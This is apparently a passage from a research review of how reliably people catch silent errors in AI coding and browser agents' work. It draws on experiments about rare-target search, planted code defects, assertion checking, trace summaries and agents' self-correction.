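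| | Agent with errors in 50% of its work | Agent with errors in 1% of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work with an error | 500 | 10 |
| Share of errors missed | 7% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 35 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Reviews for each error caught | About 2 | About 143 |

The second agent makes a fiftieth as many errors as the first, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only to about a twelfth, from 35 to 3. If the reviewer still missed only 7%, fewer than one error would get through on average. Users are still much better off with the second agent. Even a reviewer who accepted all its work unread would let through only 10 errors, compared with 35 for a careful reviewer of the first agent. The 3 missed errors would do as much harm as the 35 only if each were about twelve times as harmful.

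Reviewing, however, becomes much less rewarding. If each review takes ten minutes, the reviewer finds an error about every 20 minutes in the first agent's work, but only about once every 24 hours of reviewing, or three working days, in the second agent's. Few people would keep concentrating for that long, and a manager might reasonably question whether reviewing is a good use of their time.

The second agent's errors may also be harder to find. Experimenters can make a target rarer without making it harder to see, but an improving agent probably stops making obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors would then include a larger share of silent defects, and the reviewer would miss more than 30% of them.

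### How feedback changes the effect

In many of the search experiments, people were told after each image whether their answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in those experiments than in ones without feedback. When targets are rare, people learn after nearly every image that there was nothing to find, so they probably come to expect nothing. In experiments with road hazards and with cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people got feedback.

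In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they instead begin to apply a category more loosely as clear examples of it become rare. A developer who rarely sees a real bug might start reporting harmless style issues as bugs.

Developers seldom find out immediately whether they were right to accept a piece of work, since a wrong bill may be discovered weeks later or never. The 30% figure may therefore be too high for them. But passing tests may work much like feedback, because they appear after every job and seem to confirm that nothing was wrong, even when they could not have detected the error. There are also reasons to think the published effects are too large. Smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

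*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare ones, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays did help.

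People are also better at finding rare targets when they have a reason to care about them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards improved detection of these targets, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Falsely telling people that they missed targets can also help, but an employer who did this to developers would soon lose their trust.

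A company could imitate the bursts honestly by occasionally giving reviewers a batch of agent work with many planted errors, then showing them which ones they missed. The exercise would take time and probably lead to more false alarms afterwards. The company would also have to plant errors like the refund bug, because practice at spotting crashes and typing mistakes might not help reviewers notice a misunderstood rule.

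### Hazards that a returning person can see

Drivers have little time when they take over, but the takeover request alerts them that something needs attention, and they usually know what a hazard looks like. Developers have plenty of time but must work out for themselves whether there is a problem and where it is.

The search experiments are closer to reviewing code in that people must find the target themselves and the image stays in view until they move on. But the searchers, like the people who checked chest scans for nodules, knew what they were looking for. Most searchers also judged hundreds of similar images in a row. Answering permission prompts is more like this than taking work back when the agent finishes, because a person may answer dozens of prompts in a day and nearly all of them are harmless.

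A closer equivalent of the billing error would be a car that takes a wrong turning and, half an hour later, asks the driver to take over on a clear, empty road. The driver might take the wheel within a second and steer perfectly, but still arrive in the wrong town. Zhang and colleagues measured how long drivers took to respond, and included only studies in which drivers responded to a request or a hazard, so their results cannot show how often a driver would notice the wrong turning.

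## Experiments on whether people find errors in coding agents' work

To measure how often people notice a wrong result that gives no warning, experimenters plant errors and count the catches. Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in a coding agent's work, including the refund error in the billing example. Their 36 participants stayed at the task the whole time, so the experiment measures how well people check work when they haven't been away. It is still a useful baseline for someone who has, because participants had little chance to forget the refund rule. They had just read the requirements and could reopen them at any time.

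Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could move on. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's first version of each function came in one of three conditions.

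| Condition | The agent's code | Supplied checks | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | Nothing more |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | Find the error by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running a suitable test |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment about the problem | Get the error fixed |

Every participant met each condition once in each of two rounds. The silent defects test whether people can spot an error, unlike the visible failures, where a comment pointed out the error and nobody could continue until the checks passed. Participants ended up with correct code in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks for which the researchers have outcomes.

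### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised and two others they had not recognised, for a total of 28.

In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. These and the 40 tasks with specific checks account for 63 of the 65. In the other two, participants fixed the defect by another route, which the paper's diagram of the stages shows separately. According to the text, participants found both defects by inspecting and editing the code, but according to the diagram's caption, they found one of them through a generic check.

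| Step | Tasks that got this far | Lost at this step | Share lost | Share of all 43 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look beyond the supplied checks | 71 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| Examine a risk specific to the task | 63 | 23 | 37% | 53% |
| Produce evidence that could reveal the defect | 40 | 5 | 13% | 12% |
| Recognise what the evidence shows | 35 | 5 | 14% | 12% |
| Fix the error | 30 | 4 | 13% | 9% |

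The second row excludes the two defects that participants fixed in another way. More than half of the misses happened at this step, because people checked the code without looking for anything in particular.

A reminder to check would therefore have helped very little. If people had also looked further in the other 6 tasks, and succeeded as often as in the 65 where they did look further, they would have caught two or three more defects, raising the rate from 39% to about 43%. If they had replaced all 23 generic checks with specific ones, and succeeded as often as in the 40 tasks where they used specific checks, they would have caught about 15 more, raising the rate to 61%. The second estimate is optimistic, because people may ask the agent to "check the code" when they can't think of anything better to ask.

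In interviews afterwards, one participant described copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Both let the agent decide what might be wrong. A third noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

Telling a generic check from a specific one takes judgement. A second researcher who classified a sample of the participants' messages and tests agreed with the first 75% of the time. But the second step lost almost four times as many tasks as any other, so reclassifying a few borderline cases would not change which step lost the most.

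### Some errors were much easier to find

The 39% is an average over six very different errors.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 minutes |
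| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 minutes |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 minutes |
| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 minutes |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 minutes |

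The refund error was the easiest to catch. Anyone who has returned something to a shop knows that $50 is the wrong answer after a full refund. The error in the class schedule is less obvious. If one class runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and the next from 10:00 to 11:00, the faulty function reports a single class from 9:00 to 11:00. That looks reasonable unless a person remembers that the brief asked for only overlapping classes to be merged.

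The researchers had not seen such a wide spread when they piloted the tasks. If they had chosen six other errors, they could easily have found an overall rate of 20% or 60%, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of the share of a real agent's errors that its users will catch. The effect of absence may also depend on the error. A developer who comes back after an hour still knows what a refund is, but may well have forgotten what the brief said about back-to-back classes.

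### Confidence, time and skill

Participants missed a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect (4.3) than when they had missed it (4.1). Seeing the results of that round barely changed their confidence in the next round.

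People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. A manager would therefore learn little from asking a developer "are you sure?" but might learn more from asking "did you check this one as carefully as you usually do?" However, participants gave their ratings after the task, and finding a bug may itself make people feel thorough.

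Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who caught it must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code and running it again. Time spent is also a poor predictor of which errors people will find. The refund task took the least time on average and had the most catches, while participants spent two and a half minutes longer on the back-to-back classes task and nearly all missed the error.

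People who caught the defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43% for those who missed it. They were probably reading or thinking, though some may have been waiting for the agent. But both groups typed at about the same rate and moved the cursor about as much, so software that judged attention by those measures could not have distinguished them. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, and neither reliably showed who had caught the defect.

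Beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are uncertain, but the trend is statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People do not seem to learn to check agents' work by delegating often, perhaps because they seldom find out what they missed.

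### Checking tests and explanations that an AI wrote

A developer who doesn't want to read all the code can ask for tests and read those instead. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well this works by showing 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion from a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. For the billing function, it might state that a member's total equals the sum of their approved charges, which looks sensible but is wrong for anyone who has had a refund.

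The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. Each person saw a balanced mixture of the two, so rarity does not explain the missed errors. At these rates, a programmer given 100 correct and 100 incorrect assertions would approve 74 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones. About 41% of the approved assertions would be wrong, compared with 50% of the original set. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

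The gap was widest for a function that returned the items two lists had in common, without repeats. 92% of programmers recognised a correct assertion about it, but only 10% noticed when the assertion was incorrect. The incorrect assertion worked for most inputs but failed if the first list contained the same item twice, so programmers had to think of such a list to see the problem.

Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a bad assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They had nothing to repair, so these times are clearer evidence than the billing experiment that catching errors takes longer. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example that broke it, but mostly to confirm what they already suspected. Someone who suspects nothing may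 never try the example that would expose the error.

Programmers were no more accurate with a comment that described the assertion exactly than with no comment. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). A closing message such as "handles refunds by status" also leaves out conditions.

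Unlike in the agent experiment, neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted accuracy. This may be because skill helps people most in devising and running a test, whereas these programmers had a single line to judge. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Newer models write better assertions, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the bad ones that remain.

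A second AI can also review the code and list possible problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received such reviews. With them, the developers found more minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time and gained no confidence. The reviews drew their attention to what the AI had noticed. This could be a particular problem for someone who returns without a clear memory of the requirements, because they have no list of their own to compare with the AI's.

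Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors on a much smaller scale. Their code-completion tool suggested one line at a time to 55 students and occasionally suggested a wrong one, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keypress were far more likely to accept the bad ones (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of this correlation is automatic, since a student who accepts everything must also accept every planted error. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions missed fewer of the errors, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.26). Students who accepted fewer bad lines did not do clearly better on the whole task, probably because they could still correct a bad line later. People who use an agent often see the code only after the agent has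 finished it, so they have fewer chances to notice errors.

### After a visible failure

The visible failures in the agent experiment let Dissanayake and colleagues see whether a warning makes people more careful with the next piece of work. Overall, participants caught 14 of the 36 silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, and almost the same share of those that came after it. But among the later defects, they caught 12 of the 24 that came immediately after the failure and only 1 of the 11 that were separated from it by one correct task.

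The 11 tasks are weak evidence that a failure makes people alert and a single success makes them complacent again, because they came from only six people, who each went through the same sequence twice. If two or three of them were weak programmers, the catch rate would be low whatever the order of the tasks. Two more catches would have tripled the catch rate to 27%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, but that adjustment cannot correct for who the six people were.

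The 9% is also lower than this explanation predicts. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in the round caught 39% of silent defects. If alertness simply wore off, the six should have fallen back to about that level. Either a success after a failure leaves people less careful than they were at the start, or these six were not typical. The researchers call the result suggestive, and a larger study would be needed to settle the question.

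The comparison between rounds includes more people. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three functions had performed.

| Share of silent-defect tasks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required minimum | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
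| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Ended up with correct code | 28% | 51% |

People did not check more often in the second round, but they were more likely to recognise the defect when they had evidence that revealed it. Only the last two increases are statistically significant. Participants recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had such evidence in the first round, and in 19 of 20 in the second. Practice and suspicion may both have helped. One participant said that failing a task had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions".

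People have less reason to be suspicious outside the laboratory than in this experiment, where two thirds of the tasks began with wrong code and participants saw their results after each round. A team could recreate part of the second round by later telling developers which of the changes they accepted were faulty.

### The effort of checking

Checking also tires people. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and structured prompts. With AI, people worked faster, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload. But they also had to check and repair the model's code, which the researchers measured with an index of "verification load" that combined signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities.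 The index accounted statistically for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

The study did not vary verification load directly, so it can't prove that checking caused the fatigue. Trying to reduce the index could also be risky, because it counts pauses as load, and in the agent experiment the people who caught silent defects spent more time without typing. An interface that removed pauses might leave people less tired but worse at finding errors.

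People may not notice this effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, fitted 20 computer science students with a small device that vibrated every few seconds while they read Java code. The students pressed a button each time, and a slower response meant the reading was taking up more of their attention. They responded 11.2% more slowly with a chatbot's help than without it, but rated their workload the same. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, when the chatbot was no longer available.

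The students understood the code well in both conditions, so the extra load did no visible harm. But the snippets were at most about 70 lines long and most scores were near the maximum, which left little room to detect an effect. If the load carries over to the next activity, someone who goes straight from one agent's work to another's may start the second review with less attention than they think they have.

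*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, with an agent called OpenHands. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot worked on realistic problems with each tool. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Both tools have improved a lot since the experiment, which took place in spring 2025.

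This came with some loss of understanding. Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference in ratings could be due to chance. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. Students failed the other 40% of the agent tasks, but that figure is not a rate of missed errors, because a student could fail by running out of time as well as by accepting wrong code.

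A correct solution took 27.9 minutes, including the agent's working time, and the student had nothing to do for about 15 of those minutes. In ordinary work, people would probably turn to something else, but Chen and colleagues gave the students no other task, and one complained of just sitting there. The experiment therefore came close to the situation of a developer who leaves and returns, but did not fully reproduce it.

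### Reading the code or trying the program

Working with an agent also seems to change where people look for errors. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) reports that people looked at the running program in 83% of their exchanges with an agent and 47% of their exchanges with AI that did not act on its own. After reading the AI's output, they went to the code next 76% of the time with the simpler tool, but only 32% of the time with the agent. Their most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from typing a request to trying the program, without looking at the code or the agent's message. The kind of work may explain part of the difference, because at least some participants used the agent on projects of their own and the simpler tool for small changes to older code.

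Trying the program is a good way to find a broken button, but it is less likely to expose a silent defect unless the person happens to try the right case. A developer who opens the billing page and sees a plausible total for each member has learned almost nothing about whether the program handles refunds correctly.

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 participants left the programming to an AI, and 11 of them spent the checking stage reading its code to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind. People can check this way only if they have already thought of an approach and still remember it when the code arrives.

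In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. All but one had at some time accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. The survey relies on memory, and the first result doesn't distinguish a developer who has missed one bug in a thousand changes from one who misses a bug every day.

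Records from one company are more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined code changes at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of a change with an AI label than within a week of their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance, and it was still small after two weeks. The study calls this result suggestive because it could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary. It would also miss errors found later, such as a wrong bill that a club member queries after a month.

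## Studies of people checking the work of browser agents

A browser agent works on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling, for example to compare prices or fill a shopping basket. Someone checking its work usually has no tests to run, but they can read the trace of its actions, reopen the pages or do the task themselves.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that Microsoft Research built for studying human oversight and introduced in *Magentic-UI* (2025). The agent shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Users can change the plan or take over the browser, and the agent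 asks for approval before doing anything it cannot undo.

### Three tasks at once

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site as an alphabetical list | 10 | 5 |
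| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

These results are for the person and the agent together, so they are not rates of missed errors. A result could also be wrong because the person noticed a problem but could not fix it. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

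The aquarium task often went wrong in much the same way as the billing function. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year, so the agent had to multiply the cost of a day's tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. In six attempts it could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. If the estimate for one child's day ticket is $5 too low, the saving is $20 too small, but the answer still looks properly calculated.

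Only three of the six users noticed the estimate, and none of those three then got to the right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Two users discovered this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment, which someone who had left the agent to work would have missed.

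Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive. One said that after missing the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back". Another liked the screenshots because they helped answer "what actually happened?" Some wanted the agent to save up its questions for a single interruption, and some wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there.

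Every participant ran three tasks at once, so the study cannot show whether they would have caught more errors doing one task at a time. Some participants noticed a problem and decided not to pursue it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but trusted the agent anyway.

### Three ways to summarise a run

In the second study, participants judged finished runs by an agent that used GPT-4o. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had set each task and were now coming back to it. The researchers had summarised the runs by hand in three kinds of display.

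The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that linked to the evidence. The specification display gave much less detail about the process and instead listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the search covered only Friday trains. For museum passes, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests. All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and participants could always open the full trace.

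Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one. Participants could call the answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to confirm it.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
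| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, so these figures do not establish that the specification display was best. The errors shown with the flowchart may just have been harder to find. The marking also varied. "Too little information" counted as a catch for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

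The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. Even so, checking the agent's answer took about as long as participants had expected the whole task to take by hand, which was seven to eight minutes. They also opened the original trace most often with the specification display, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. Some found that a list of requirements included too little about how the agent had reached its answer.

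### A sensible process and a wrong answer

Six of the 12 participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Four of the 12 pointed to the existence of supporting evidence.

A sensible process is a good sign only if wrong answers usually come from less sensible processes. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, 180 would then have a sensible-looking process, and 95 of those would be right. Seeing such a process should raise a person's confidence that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%.

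A flowchart can reveal a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended, and one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. But the flowchart looks the same whether the agent performs a step well or badly. In the billing example, a box labelled "handle refunds" would be reassuring even if the agent had handled them incorrectly.

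The list of assumptions is more promising for errors like that one. A line such as "refunded charges count the same as cancelled ones" would show the developer the agent's decision. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. However, people wrote these lists after studying the runs. An agent would have to recognise that it had made an assumption before it could report one.

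### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these displays in a new interface. It kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The agent used GPT-5. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each answer.

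| | Plain trace | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. Participants caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that participants took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

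Twelve participants were too few for precise estimates. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for participants' confidence barely excludes zero. It is also based on only 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation treats these as independent even though the same person could have missed two of them.

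The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. With the plain trace they also wrongly rejected two right answers, which accounts for the new interface's two extra correct judgements. With so few judgements, the true rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the study cannot rule out that the new interface helps people catch them. The study is stronger evidence that people miss many errors even when they know that finding them is their job.

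The rise in confidence is more worrying because a manager could no longer have used participants' confidence to decide which answers needed a second look. With the plain trace, their confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise found that people were often confident when they missed errors in code.

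The ticks may have contributed. They were based on the agent's account, so the display showed a green tick if the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check. Nine checked calculations, for example, and some who did such checks missed an error elsewhere.

Errors of omission are particularly hard to catch in this way. One question asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, but the agent gave only Susan Wagner. A participant could check all the evidence about Wagner and find nothing wrong, because the error was the two missing names. One participant said they were trusting the agent's search to be complete, "but I can't really check that".

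The participants had not written the requests, so they lacked the earlier knowledge of the tasks that people would have in real use. The request also stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to remember it as people would in real use. They could use the browser freely, and many did the task again. The researchers think this may have evened out accuracy between the interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

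### Reopening the pages

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by browser agents using o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025. The agents took an average of 12 steps, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. The tool of the same name uses a language model to pick out the pages an answer is based on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters in place, which makes it easier to redo part of the task.

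In one run, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park and returned an address that looked plausible. On the reopened page, the user can see the wrong location, change it to Detroit and get the right list without setting the other filters again.

Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer each time. With HANSEL they succeeded in 46 of 56 trials, compared with 42 of 56 when they had the agent's answer, links to its sources and the log. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without. The difference in time is statistically significant, but the difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance. The third Magentic-UI study likewise found that a better display made checking less work without clearly making it more accurate.

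### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 web tasks with a GPT-4o agent. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6.

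Users stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated itself, or met an obstacle such as a complicated menu. They also stepped in because of preferences they had not stated. Some had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and thought of the brand they wanted only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. A person who is away gets no such reminder before the toothpaste is in the basket.

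The researchers used a clustering method to sort the participants into four groups by how they worked.

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | Left nearly everything to the agent |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Usually finished the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Passed control back and forth |
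| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently returned control to the agent |

The researchers set the number of groups to four, so the data do not prove that there are exactly four kinds of user. The styles also do not show who supervised best, because the records contain only the problems that users acted on. A hands-off user may have had an agent that made no mistakes, or may have missed all of the agent's mistakes.

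Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask for help at those moments. In a test with 37 interventions, the best model predicted eight and gave about as many false alarms. It was right on 85% of steps, the same as a program that always predicted no intervention. Users still rated an agent with this kind of prediction 37% higher than the original. The ratings came mostly from new participants, and people may like being asked less often even if they then miss more errors.

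### Finding the fault after a failure

People who notice that an agent has failed still have to find out what went wrong. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people recordings of three web tasks each and told them that the agent had failed. All six found problems, such as a filter that the agent had not applied. On one travel site, an agent asked to add adults had pressed the "+" button beside "children".

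Participants spent about 15 minutes finding the faults in their three runs, or five minutes per run, while the runs typically lasted between one and three minutes. Participants often paused and replayed the recordings but were still not always sure what had caused a fault. One participant could not tell whether the agent had clicked a search box incorrectly or the website had a glitch.

Participants spent about as long again writing better instructions for the agent, which used GPT-4o. Their edits raised its success rate by only about five percentage points over its existing plan. One participant said they could have done the task themselves in that time. The participants had a large advantage over someone who returns to a finished run, because they knew there was an error to find.

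### Errors that agents fix themselves

Some errors need no human attention because the agent corrects them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's website. It noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. The researchers looked for errors of this kind in 1,259 recorded runs.

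| Tasks and model | Errors | Corrected by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, GPT-5 | 201 | 66 (33%) |
| Desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 268 (46%) |
| Desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 226 (66%) |
| Desktop tasks, Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 165 (61%) |

The desktop tasks included some work in browsers. The difference between web and desktop tasks may come from the models or the software around them, since no model did both kinds of task. Among the desktop runs, the newer Claude model corrected far more of its errors than the older one, and it also did so on the tasks where all three models had made errors.

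When agents recovered from their errors, half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78. An alert about every error would therefore often call a person back to a problem the agent had already solved. But waiting for the agent to recover would often fail on web tasks, where most errors were never corrected.

Agents that corrected every recorded error completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 18% for those that corrected only some and 21% for those that corrected none. Easy tasks probably contribute to this pattern, since agents can more easily recover from errors in them and complete them. But seeing an agent fix one mistake is a poor reason to assume that it has fixed the others.

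Ideally, an agent would call for help only with errors that it will not correct itself. Duan and colleagues built a method that tries to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. The method identified 59% to 75% of the uncorrected errors, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were right. The researchers did not test whether people who received such warnings would rescue the tasks.

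Agents probably recover from errors more often when the website shows that something has gone wrong. An agent that types into the address bar ends up on the wrong page, but one that guesses a ticket price can finish its calculation without meeting an obstacle. If so, the errors that remain when the person returns will tend to be ones that gave the agent no sign of trouble, and they will give the person little sign either.

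### How current agents compare

Browser agents are now much better than those in the user studies. *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单* (沈, 2026) reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 12% in 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leading models, to 90% in August 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

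Ordinary websites can be harder for agents. 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) reports a score of 33% on ClawBench, a test of everyday tasks on real websites.

The high scores make the catch rates in the user studies a poor guide to current practice. In the two Magentic-UI studies of finished runs, between half and two thirds of the answers were wrong. Someone whose agent is nearly always right has much less reason to be suspicious. The search experiments suggest that this person would miss a larger share of the agent's errors, though the agent would make far fewer of them.

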